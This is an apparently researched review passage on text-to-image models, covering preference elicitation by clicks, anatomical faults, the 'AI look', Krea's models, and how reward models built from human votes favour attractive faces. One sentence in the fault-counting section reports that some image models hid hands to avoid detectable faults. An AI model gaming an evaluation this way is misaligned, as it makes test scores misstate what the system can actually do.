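In each round, the user sees eight pictures and marks each one as liked or disliked. A vision-language model then labels the pictures using the list of 26 features. For a feature without a natural order, such as art style, the program computes an odds ratio for each value:

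$$\text{OR} = \frac{A \cdot D}{B \cdot C}$$

For watercolour, $A$ is the number of watercolours the user liked and $B$ the number they disliked. $C$ and $D$ are the same counts for pictures in other styles. All four counts start at 1 to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose four of the eight pictures are watercolours, and the user likes three of them and one of the others. The ratio is (4 × 4)/(2 × 2) = 4, so watercolour is four times as likely to come up in the next round as a style with a ratio of 1.

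The program adds up the counts over all rounds but gives less weight to uninformative rounds. If all eight pictures are watercolours, we can't tell from the clicks whether the user likes watercolour, so the round's weight for that value is zero. The weight is 1 if four of the eight are watercolours and 0.54 if seven are.

Features with an order, such as brightness, need a different calculation. If a user likes medium brightness and rejects both extremes, the liked and disliked pictures may have the same average brightness. The program therefore compares how far the liked and disliked pictures lie from the average of the liked ones. If the disliked pictures are further away by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the program keeps the next pictures near that average. Otherwise it keeps trying brightness levels at random.

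The program also settles the features in three stages, starting with overall style and mood, then composition and lighting, and finally fine detail. In the knight example, it had settled on an outdoor scene in classical watercolour by round 4 and a wide view from below by round 9, and had added warm, dim colours by round 12.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 15 people, who each tried to match ten target pictures. The researchers compared it with APPO, which has an AI model interpret the whole history of clicks at once, and with a language model that rewrites the prompt without feedback. Sessions lasted at most 15 rounds.

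| Method | Average rounds | CLIP similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting without feedback | 15 (set to the maximum) | 0.791 |
| APPO | 13.93 | 0.831 |
| Clicks with separate features | 11.20 | 0.865 |

Without the three stages, the new method needed 14.63 rounds. People often like a picture for one feature, and if the program updates all 26 features at once, a click on that picture also counts in favour of the other 25. In a second experiment, participants had no target and followed their own taste. They again needed fewer rounds than with APPO, and reported less mental effort and frustration.

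The study is small, and its conditions favoured quick progress. Participants received training and were told not to change their minds, whereas real users often discover what they want along the way. The same image model made the targets and the attempts, so it could produce every target. Even so, an average session took about 90 pictures and six minutes of waiting. Clicking also can't reveal a preference that isn't on the list, such as one about the knight's helmet.

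### Questions, reference pictures and edits

Many users get closer to their intent by trying again. Jahani and colleagues ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, and found that about half of the improvement came from the better model and the other half from people changing how they wrote. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer on average. They had no special training, and users at all skill levels seemed to benefit. People can learn this way only if they see the effect of their own words, so hidden rewriting of prompts can get in the way.

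A clarifying question could settle the detail about the helmet in seconds. But it is hard to choose which questions to ask, because fixing all 26 of Wang and colleagues' features would take more than 60 yes-or-no questions. Users also have to know the answers. Wang and colleagues left text-based methods out of their comparison for that reason, so their results don't show whether a few good questions would have been faster than 11 rounds of clicks.

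A reference picture can convey a palette or a kind of light that the user can't describe, but it doesn't show which of its features matter. If the novelist uploads a painting of a knight on horseback for its colours, the system may copy the horse. The participants in Wang and colleagues' first experiment had the target in front of them, so they could have uploaded it to a product that accepts pictures. The second experiment is therefore closer to the situation the method is meant for.

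There is good evidence that models can carry out single editing requests. On ImgEdit-Bench, a test of edits such as removing or replacing an object, *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports a score of 4.51 for its editing model and 4.64 when the model reasons about the instruction first. These scores measure whether the model follows an instruction, not whether the user gets the intended picture.

None of these studies compares questions, reference pictures, edits and clicks with the same users, so the choice among them rests mostly on reasoning. An edit suits the shop owner, who can name what is wrong. The novelist may find clicking easier if every knight so far looks wrong but it's hard to say why.

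## What people dislike in images that look realistic

Some pictures contain errors that a viewer can point to, such as a knight with six fingers on one hand or a rose stem that passes through his glove. Others show nothing impossible, but viewers dislike them because the skin looks like wax, the knight resembles every other knight the model has generated, or the scene is too glossy for a horror game. People mostly agree that extra fingers are wrong, so developers can count them and train models to avoid them. The other complaints depend on the viewer's taste, what else the viewer has seen and what the picture is for.

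### Hands, limbs and impossible objects

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SalArt-VQA*, sort visible structural faults into five kinds:

| Kind of fault | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Wrong count of small parts | A sixth finger, a missing wheel |
| Impossible connection | An arm that merges with a table, a strap that cuts through a shoulder |
| One malformed part | A hand that ends in a smooth lump |
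| Impossible body | A third arm, a horse without hind legs |
| Impossible scene | A wrong reflection, a floating cup, garbled lettering |

Zhang and colleagues searched about 13,000 pictures from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein for such faults. To find more of them, they favoured scenes in which something hides part of a body, limbs cross, water or glass reflects a subject, or things touch and lean on each other. Imagen 4 made the fewest obvious errors, and Midjourney's were mostly in hands and limbs. They kept only the clearest cases, so their collection doesn't show how often the models fail.

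Hands are a well-known problem in generated images. *ArtifactLens* (2026) lists the most frequent labels in five collections of image faults, and a hand fault ranks first in each, with a share of 24 to 63 percent. Hands are small and intricate, and most viewers know what one should look like.

### Marking the faults by hand

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) reported an early measurement of how common these faults were. They took 18,000 pictures, most of them photorealistic, from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection made mainly with versions of Stable Diffusion. Three annotators examined each picture and clicked on every spot that looked implausible and, separately, every spot that contradicted the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height.

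The annotators then clicked on the words in the prompt that the picture did not match. If the prompt was "a man jumping into a river" and the man was standing, they would mark "jumping". Finally, they rated the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, looks and overall quality. Liang and colleagues averaged the ratings and the maps of clicks, and used a majority vote to decide which words to count as mismatched.

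Only about 10 percent of the pictures had no implausible details. In the test set of 995 pictures, 69 had no spot marked as implausible and 144 had none marked as contradicting the prompt. This standard is strict, because one click from any of the three annotators counted. The annotators agreed fairly well on the ratings. All three gave the same rating to about 25 percent of the pictures, and their ratings were within a point of each other for about 85 percent.

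Liang and colleagues also trained a network to predict these judgments. Its plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, compared with 0.01 for PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people choose. They then used the predicted ratings to pick good training pictures for Muse, a different image generator. Six people compared Muse's pictures from before and after this training and found the new ones more plausible in 52 percent of cases and less plausible in 17 percent.

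### Newer counts

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, had annotators check 343,269 pictures from later models. The table sets their results beside the public vote, where the September ranking has a matching version:

| Model | Pictures with a visible fault | Elo score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 37.0% | 841 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 42.1% | 847 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 42.7% | 803 |
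| Kolors 1.0 | 51.5% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 58.5% | 839 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 60.4% | – |

About 62 percent of the faulty pictures had incorrect human anatomy, and 36 percent had elements that overlapped or interacted in impossible ways. The rates are well below the 90 percent that Liang and colleagues found, but the prompts and labelling rules differed, so the drop doesn't measure progress exactly.

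FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are only 2 points apart in the public vote, although annotators found faults in far more of Stable Diffusion's pictures. Either its pictures have other strengths that offset the faults, or many voters overlook or forgive the faults.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to find faults and used it to test 14 image generators on 800 new prompts. GPT Image 1 did best, but 37 percent of its pictures were faulty or lacked the requested subject. The figure was 55 percent for prompts about people and 9 percent for prompts about objects.

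FLUX.1 dev came a close second and beat the newer Seedream 3.0. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to FLUX.1 dev drawing subjects in common, stable poses, whereas Seedream 3.0 makes richer, more attractive pictures in which more can go wrong. Voters seem to prefer the richer ones. In September, Seedream 3.0 was 118 points ahead of FLUX.1 dev, a lead that predicts it would win 66 of 100 comparisons. A developer can therefore lower a model's fault count by making its pictures duller. Some models even hid the hands, so the test had to check that the requested subject was there.

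These automatic counts are rough. When the fault-finding model flagged a picture, it was right 78 percent of the time, and it caught 64 percent of the faulty pictures. General-purpose vision-language models can be much worse. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99 percent of the faulty pictures but also half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer than 5 percent of the faulty pictures, while the human raters noticed all of them. Newer vision-language models may do better. None of the hand counts covers the image generators that led the ranking in late 2026, so their fault rate is unclear.

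### The "AI look"

A picture with no structural faults can still be recognisable as AI-made. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes the "AI look" as waxy skin, overly smooth textures, generic compositions and a clinical polish. People also complain about strong colours, centred subjects and backgrounds that are always out of focus.

All of these features occur in real photographs. Portrait photographers blur backgrounds on purpose, and magazines smooth skin. People complain that image models apply all of them together without being asked, even in a picture of a tired commuter at a bus stop.

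*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports the cues that people in an earlier study said they used to recognise AI portraits. The most common was a painting-like appearance, mentioned by 68.6 percent of participants, followed by texture at 65.3 percent. Only 42.8 percent mentioned the eyes. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that people's written reasons for suspecting a picture concern either its visual quality (waxy skin, for example) or the realism of what it shows (a sixth finger, for example). Both studies are about detection, and someone can recognise the look of AI images and still like it.

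Part of the look is the absence of flaws that cameras leave. A checklist in *GenShield* (2026), a paper on detecting and correcting AI images, contrasts the lens blur, sensor noise and visible pores of real photographs with the "too clean" textures of generated images. Some developers now train models to avoid this problem. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), a vision-language model checks whether visible skin has pores and small differences in tone, and whether the pose is physically possible. The answers count towards the image model's training reward.

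Strong guidance is one cause of the saturated colour, and automatic beauty scores may contribute to the other disliked features. According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's explanation, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor favours blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Many such scorers shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it. Each pixel of the shrunken picture replaces about 21 pixels of a 1,024 by 1,024 original, so pores disappear and the scorer can hardly distinguish skin from wax. Developers who select training pictures by such a score therefore get no warning when the texture is wrong.

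### Sameness, and polish in the wrong place

People may like one glossy portrait but tire of the style after seeing dozens. Rassin and colleagues measured how often models repeat the same content, such as round cookies or white princesses. The evidence that models also repeat a style is weaker. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many systems have converged on "a narrow set of default aesthetics", but this is a competitor's impression rather than a measurement.

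Lee and colleagues trained a prompt rewriter with rewards for good pictures, and found that such a rewriter can settle on a single safe style that always scores well. An ordinary reward scores each picture separately, so it doesn't fall when many pictures look the same. They added a second reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same prompt. When they tried to phase it out during training, the pictures quickly became more alike, so they kept it to the end.

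A polished image can also be unsuitable for its purpose. Krea (2026), announcing Krea 2, complains that image models tend to return something "polished, safe, and nice". That suits a perfume advert, but a film-maker who needs a snapshot from a 1990s family album wants harsh flash, a tilted horizon and perhaps a thumb over the lens. Lee and colleagues point out that filters for image quality may reject a blurry picture even when the blur is deliberate, so these filters work against the film-maker from the start.

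### The argument against averaging tastes

In July 2025, the image-generation company Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea dev, an open model meant to avoid the AI look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls it "opinionated". Krea's team argued that feedback from many people helps with anatomy, lettering and prompt faithfulness because each has a right answer, but that beauty has none. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises their finding that mixing tastes produces bland compromises with symmetrical compositions, soft textures and poor colour.

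A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let $x$ be how cold the colours of a picture are, from 0 to 10. The novelist from the earlier example wants 2 and the game designer wants 8. If each person's displeasure grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, the average is

$$\tfrac12\left[(x-2)^2+(x-8)^2\right]=(x-5)^2+9$$

This is lowest at 5, a lukewarm picture that neither of them wanted. But averaging produces a bland picture only if people tolerate a compromise reasonably well. Suppose each person is satisfied only by a picture within 2 points of their ideal. Then 5 satisfies nobody, and the best average comes from giving one of them what they want and ignoring the other.

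Krea chose one taste and trained its model for it. The team started from a raw model that Black Forest Labs had not yet tuned for looks. They fine-tuned it on hand-picked pictures and some generated by their earlier model, Krea 1, then trained it on preferences collected in-house. According to Weights & Biases, fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger sets of mixed quality, and training on public preference collections tended to bring back symmetry, soft texture and bland composition.

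That last result may have causes other than averaging. Pick-a-Pic consists mostly of pictures from old versions of Stable Diffusion, and a newer model that learns from choices among them may pick up their soft textures even if all the voters have the same taste. Krea's in-house data also differed from the public collections in its pictures, annotators and quality control, as well as in taste. A cleaner test would use the same pictures twice, once with one person's choices and once with a crowd's.

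### What the public vote shows

In the late September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, FLUX.1 Krea dev scored 844 and the ordinary FLUX.1 dev scored 841. The margins of error are 9 and 7 points, so this is a tie. The comparison is fairly good because the two models share an architecture and probably differ mainly in their later training.

The two models tied, although there were enough votes to show a clear preference for either look. If the two errors are independent, the true gap probably lies between 8 points in favour of FLUX.1 dev and 14 in favour of Krea's version, which means Krea's version would win between 49 and 52 times in 100.

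The ranking also doesn't support the publisher's claims. Black Forest Labs reported that the model beat earlier open models in human tests and matched the closed FLUX1.1 pro. In September, FLUX1.1 pro was 46 points ahead, a lead that predicts 57 wins in 100 comparisons. Two open models from earlier in 2025, Infinity 8B and HiDream-I1-Dev, were about 30 points ahead. The company's tests may have used different prompts and judges.

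The tie counts against the view that most viewers are tired of the AI look and would choose a model without it. It is compatible with weaker versions of Krea's argument, because voters could produce the same score by being indifferent or by being divided. If 30 percent of voters picked Krea's version nine times in ten and the rest picked it one time in three, it would win about 50 times in 100. A model built around a particular taste should divide people in this way, but seeing the division would require each person's votes.

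Krea's version might also win votes on skin texture and lose as many on prompt faithfulness. Its model card, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, says the model focuses on aesthetic photography and warns that how well it follows a prompt depends heavily on how the user writes the prompt. Losses in posters or drawings could cancel out gains in portraits.

The people who complain most about the AI look tend to see hundreds of generated pictures. A voter compares two pictures for one prompt and can't tell that a model lights every face the same way. Professionals may therefore be right about the look even if most voters don't mind it in a single picture. To test this, researchers could show people twenty pictures from each model at once and ask which set they would rather work with.

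### From one taste to many

Tuning a model to one taste helps users who share it, but a novelist gains nothing from a model tuned to a game designer's taste. Krea trained Krea 2 from scratch and announced it in May 2026. The company still used hand-picked data but aimed for a wide range of styles.

The difference begins with the first stage of training. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, pictures that their captioning models couldn't describe well, and all the AI-generated images they could detect. They found that even a small share of AI images biased the results, because such images are easier to learn. They used beauty and quality scores only to drop extremely poor pictures. They argue that an ugly picture with an accurate caption is useful because it teaches the model what to avoid when a user asks it to.

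Lee and colleagues next trained a separate version of the model on a small, hand-picked set of beautiful pictures for each visual domain, then merged the versions into one. They report that this stage helped most with excessive saturation and poor texture, which were common in earlier versions of the model. Those earlier versions hadn't yet been trained on people's preferences, so averaged tastes can't be the whole cause of the AI look.

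The preference training again relied on in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks. It also included a separate reward for correct structure, because rewarding only beauty and prompt faithfulness allowed extra fingers and malformed limbs. The beauty reward is still a single score learned from the in-house choices, so Krea 2 still applies one taste to everybody by default. But users can change the style by supplying one or more reference pictures, setting how strongly each should influence the result, and mixing them. According to Lee and colleagues, the hard part was keeping the subject of a reference picture from leaking into the result along with its style.

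Voters like Krea 2 far better than its predecessor, Krea 1. In September, Krea 2 Large scored 1026 and Krea 1 scored 819, which means Krea 2 Large would be expected to win 77 of 100 comparisons between them. But Krea 2 differs from Krea 1 in nearly every way, including its architecture and training data, and FLUX.2 flex scored just as well. Krea has since withdrawn FLUX.1 Krea from its own service.

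## How human choices are turned into a score

Krea trained its models partly on choices by in-house annotators. People can't judge every picture a model makes during training, so developers collect a limited number of choices and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives an image and its prompt a score meant to predict human preference. The taste this score reflects depends on the prompts, the people choosing and the question they are asked.

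### Collecting prompts and choices

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) selected 10,000 prompts on varied subjects, each with four to nine pictures, from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) drew on the same collection but found that about 15 percent of its prompts name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT remove such style words and rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence, then made pictures from the new prompts. Annotators therefore didn't face prompts that combined conflicting styles, such as a Renaissance oil painting and a hyperrealistic picture, but their votes provide little information about the styles users ask for.

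Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where a user types a prompt, sees two pictures made from it, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt.

Other researchers ask people to rank several pictures. A ranking of four pictures contains six pairs, so Wu and colleagues got 645,090 training comparisons from 107,515 rankings. These comparisons carry less information than the same number of separate choices, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

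### Fitting the score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the results of paired comparisons. Let $r(y,x)$ be the score of picture $x$ for prompt $y$. The predicted probability that a person chooses picture $x_w$ over picture $x_l$ is

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(y,x_w)-r(y,x_l)\right)}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$ over all recorded choices. For each choice, $x_w$ is the picture the person chose and $x_l$ is the one they rejected.

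For the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a white wall", suppose the network gives a score of 1.2 to the picture in afternoon light and 0.4 to the one under a greenish strip light. The difference is 0.8, so the network predicts that 69 people in 100 would choose the afternoon picture. If the next voter chooses it, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the voter chooses the greenish picture, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. In both cases, training pushes the chosen picture's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the voter's choice, so the unexpected vote pushes more than twice as hard (0.69 against 0.31).

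Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The formula is the same as the Elo formula but in different units, and a difference of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points. However, an Elo score rates a whole image model, while a reward model scores one picture for one prompt.

If 70 percent of voters choose the afternoon light, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, the difference at which the formula predicts 70 percent. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension to rankings, which treats each ranking as a series of choices in which the voter picks the best of all the pictures, then the best of the rest, and so on.

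*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that several seemingly different loss functions reduce to the Bradley-Terry loss. It also modifies that loss by having the network output an average and a spread for each picture's score, to represent uncertainty. If both bicycle pictures had a spread of 1, the predicted share for the one with afternoon light would fall from 69 to 64 percent. Adding the spread raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test from 70.6 to 72.8 percent, and by less than a percentage point on three other tests.

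### Who voted, and on what question

| Reward model | Who chose | Task | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Annotators from a labelling company | Rank 4 to 9 pictures | 136,892 pairs |
| PickScore (2023) | 4,375 users of the Pick-a-Pic app | Pick one of two pictures, or a tie | 583,747 choices |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 50 hired labellers | Rank 4 pictures (9 or 10 for the test) | 798,090 pairs |
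| HPSv3 (2025) | Mostly screened annotators, 9 to 19 per pair | Pick one of two pictures | 1.17 million pairs |

Instructions to annotators differ in how they treat a picture that looks good but doesn't match its prompt. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture from 1 to 7 for match to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, then ranked the set. Fidelity meant that things had their proper form. A unicorn, for example, should have one horn. ImageReward's guidelines usually put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt.

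Pick-a-Pic asked users to click on the image they preferred. HPSv2's labellers ranked images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Its guidelines told them to rank a clearly better-looking picture higher even if the other matched the prompt better, and to consider the prompt only when the two looked about equally good. For the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", the guidelines rank a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a badly distorted one. HPSv3's annotators were told to "not only consider the text and image correlation" but also weigh detail, artistry and other qualities.

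A high score from any of these models therefore doesn't show that a picture matches its prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, the reward model they trained on Pick-a-Pic, sometimes gave a higher score to the more attractive picture even when it followed the prompt less closely.

### Accuracy and agreement

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the picture that people chose. Ma and colleagues compared several models on the test data of all four projects. The last column gives human figures from the papers that introduced the tests, all in percent:

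| Test data | LAION-Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Pick-a-Pic's | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 | 68.0 |
| HPSv2's | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 78.1 |
| HPSv3's | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 | – |

The figures for the reward models from 2022 and 2023 are out of date. Those models did well mainly on pictures from their own time, and none of them exceeded 66 percent on HPSv3's test, which includes newer image models such as FLUX.1 dev. HPSv3 predates the image models that led the rankings in late 2026. A newer reward model learned from about 5 million votes on Arena's site.

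HPSv3's lead on its own test came from both a larger network and new data. When Ma and colleagues replaced its 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with CLIP, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 63.5 percent, and a 2-billion-parameter version reached 66.3 percent. When they kept the large network but trained it on HPSv2's data alone, accuracy was 66.6 percent.

Several scores match people's choices more often than another person does, but a score can do this just by learning the average taste. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer picture A to picture B. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, while a program that always picks A agrees with 80 percent of people. Wu and colleagues also compared single annotators with the group's average ranking and found 85.0 percent agreement, slightly above HPSv2's accuracy.

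By the same reasoning, if two people agree 65.3 percent of the time, as ImageReward's annotators did, a score can match individual choices at most roughly 78 percent of the time. HPSv3 reached 66.8 percent on that test, less than two points above the original ImageReward, so there is probably room to improve.

HPSv2's test is much easier. Its annotators agreed from 61.6 percent of the time, when comparing two older systems of similar quality, to 93.1 percent, when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a small version of OpenAI's early GLIDE model. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor got 76.8 percent of pairs right without receiving the prompt, so many pairs evidently differ so much in looks that the prompt hardly matters. As image models become more alike in quality, people should agree less often on which image is better.

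In Pick-a-Pic's test, friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to guess which picture each user had chosen. They could read the prompt but didn't know what the user had in mind, and they scored 68.0 percent. Random guessing scores 56.8 percent, because a tie in either the user's choice or the guess earns half a point. The guessers did not do much better than that, which suggests that the prompt leaves out much of what the user wants. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5 percent superhuman, meaning better than these guessers, but a lead of 2.5 points on 500 pairs could be luck.

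### What an average leaves out

Suppose 60 percent of voters always choose a knight in warm colours, as the novelist would, and 40 percent always choose one in cold colours, as the game designer would. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the warm picture scores $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher. A program that keeps the higher-scoring picture will keep the warm one every time, even though 40 percent of voters prefer the cold one. The network would learn the same difference if every voter chose the warm picture 60 percent of the time, so the score can't show whether there is a minority with a firm preference. HPSv3's spread can't show this either, because it can indicate that a choice is uncertain but not who prefers what.

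Screening annotators further narrows the range of tastes the score reflects. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images, and the artists agreed 80 percent of the time. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs. If the pairs are independent, someone who agrees with the artists on 90 percent of all pairs passes 96 percent of the time, and someone who agrees on 70 percent passes 24 percent of the time. Someone who clicks at random almost never passes. The test keeps out careless annotators, but also many careful ones whose taste differs from the artists'. Showing people the same pair twice would catch much of the carelessness without testing their taste.

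Ma and colleagues also discarded newly annotated pairs whose confidence score, computed from the annotators' votes, was below 0.95. A pair could pass with less than 95 percent agreement. In one of their examples, eight of nine annotators made the same choice and the confidence was 0.98. The filter covered only 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. The rest came from the three older collections and from choices that Midjourney users made for themselves.

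Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that such filters discard disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up. They add that almost 89 percent of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40 years old. They argue that image models end up serving "an imaginary, abstract person" instead of the actual user. They also found that reward models give lower scores to deliberately unattractive pictures even when the prompt asks for them.

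There is a good case for filtering, since a single dissenting vote may be a mistake, and some of HPSv3's annotators spent only about a second on a pair. HPSv3 also predicts the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users better than PickScore does, though its training data included 350,000 of Pick-a-Pic's pairs. Filtering may well improve predictions of the typical choice, but it leaves only pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, so a network can't learn from them where people's preferences differ.

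### Learning one person's taste

A reward model for a single person needs data that show who made each choice. Wu and colleagues didn't record this, but Pick-a-Pic labels each choice with an anonymous user number. *Personalize at Test Time*, a paper from October 2026, uses these numbers to fit personal rewards to the 631 users with the most recorded pairs, then tests the rewards on 50 further choices from each user. Fifty choices measure the accuracy for one user only to within about 13 percentage points, but the 31,550 choices from all users are enough for a reliable average. The method's usefulness for ordinary users is harder to judge from this group, because most people record far fewer choices.

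Liu and colleagues describe other approaches, such as learning a whole distribution of preferences or training on several goals that may conflict. These treat people more fairly but are more complex, and developers still have to decide how to balance competing tastes. People's preferences also change over time.

Other researchers try to learn more from each vote. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, cite a study in which a model trained on a carefully chosen 5 percent of a preference collection did better than one trained on the full collection. They argue that a model learns little from comparing two pictures that differ in every respect, and more from comparing similar pictures with small differences.

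Bansal and colleagues start from the picture a person preferred and make many altered copies by combining random changes to its quality, structure and appearance. They plot the copies by their ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics scores, remove those too close to the original, sort the rest into clusters, and pick a varied selection from each. Each selected copy becomes the losing picture in a new training pair. They call the set of copies a local preference neighborhood.

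These neighborhoods group pictures, not people with similar taste. The method assumes that the original is better than its altered copies, so nobody votes on the new pairs. That assumption is reasonable for a smeared face, but if the changes include blur, the method would teach a model to avoid the blur that the film-maker wants in a snapshot from an old family album. The map consists of two average scores, so the method also can't recover disagreements lost in the averaging.

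### Attractive faces

Voters can also be swayed by something unrelated to the question. Mannering and colleagues, whose edited portraits showed what drives the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, also had 47 people rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by fidelity or quality, and the others by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

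The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws of AI generation couldn't affect it. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both for quality (p = 0.0018) and for aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetics, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.028). Faces that participants found more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, but familiar faces did not.

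This is hardly an error under the aesthetic instruction, since people may enjoy looking at attractive faces. It is more worrying under the other instruction, because an attractive face doesn't make a photograph technically better. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

### How far looks can move a ranking

To see how this could affect a public ranking, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices in 10,000 simulated Elo contests. These pitted the less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness 34.1) against the more attractive generated faces (67.9). The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which means they would be expected to win 67 of every 100 comparisons.

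In the reverse contest, the more attractive real photographs led the less attractive generated faces by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller, at 9.8 points instead of 33.8. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. Two results are too few to rely on, but they give no sign that voters favored the photographs for being real.

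Mannering and colleagues chose the pictures to create these gaps, and they present the simulation as evidence of a weakness, not as a measurement of any existing ranking. On a real site, a model would gain this much only from portraits in which its faces were much more attractive than its rivals'.

### The same leaning in reward models

Mannering and colleagues also ran five preference models on their 16,000 edited portraits, which cover 40 attributes at four strengths each. The table shows how strongly the scores rose or fell with the edits. HPSv2.1 is an updated HPSv2, and MPS is another model trained on human choices.

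| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was the strongest influence on four of the five models, although for MPS it tied with a pointy nose after rounding. Several of these models started from CLIP, but attractiveness was not among the five strongest influences on CLIP, so its effect probably comes from the human choices. More detailed captions usually weakened this influence, but eliminated it only for ImageReward.

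The editing program may have changed other things along with attractiveness, such as image quality, so Mannering and colleagues also ran HPSv3 on real photographs from two collections. The correlation between attractiveness and the score was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in the scores. Attractiveness was still the best single predictor among the 40 attributes.

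Researchers then used the scores to steer image models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and fine-tuned a small face generator with PickScore. The faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In another experiment, they adjusted only the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller run with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

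These experiments measured attractiveness with a network that agreed with human labels on only 81 percent of test photographs. The network is too inaccurate to judge a single face, but measurement error can't easily explain such a large change in the average.

### Changing the question or correcting the score

The simplest remedy, asking about quality instead of aesthetic preference, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. ImageReward's procedure may also help, because its annotators rated several qualities before ranking. But ImageReward also uses a different network, so the procedure may not be the reason for its weaker leaning. Participants who took longer over the survey showed less of the effect, although this could be chance.

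Mannering and colleagues also propose correcting the scores afterwards. Their rule is that attractiveness should affect a score only if the prompt mentions it. For other prompts, they replace the score $S$ with

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose the two numbers $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

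The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between $A$ and $\hat S$, which measures how much knowing $A$ helps to predict $\hat S$ and is zero if it doesn't help at all. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The correction was fitted on 1,000 pictures from each of five image models and tested on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all combinations of scoring model and image model, correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to 0.11 or less.

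The correction depends on a network trained on attractiveness ratings from particular groups of people, so their taste affects the score. It also leaves the recorded votes unchanged, so any new reward model trained on them will need correcting too. Mannering and colleagues therefore consider the effect of the wording their more durable finding.

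## How models are fine-tuned on preferences, and what it improves

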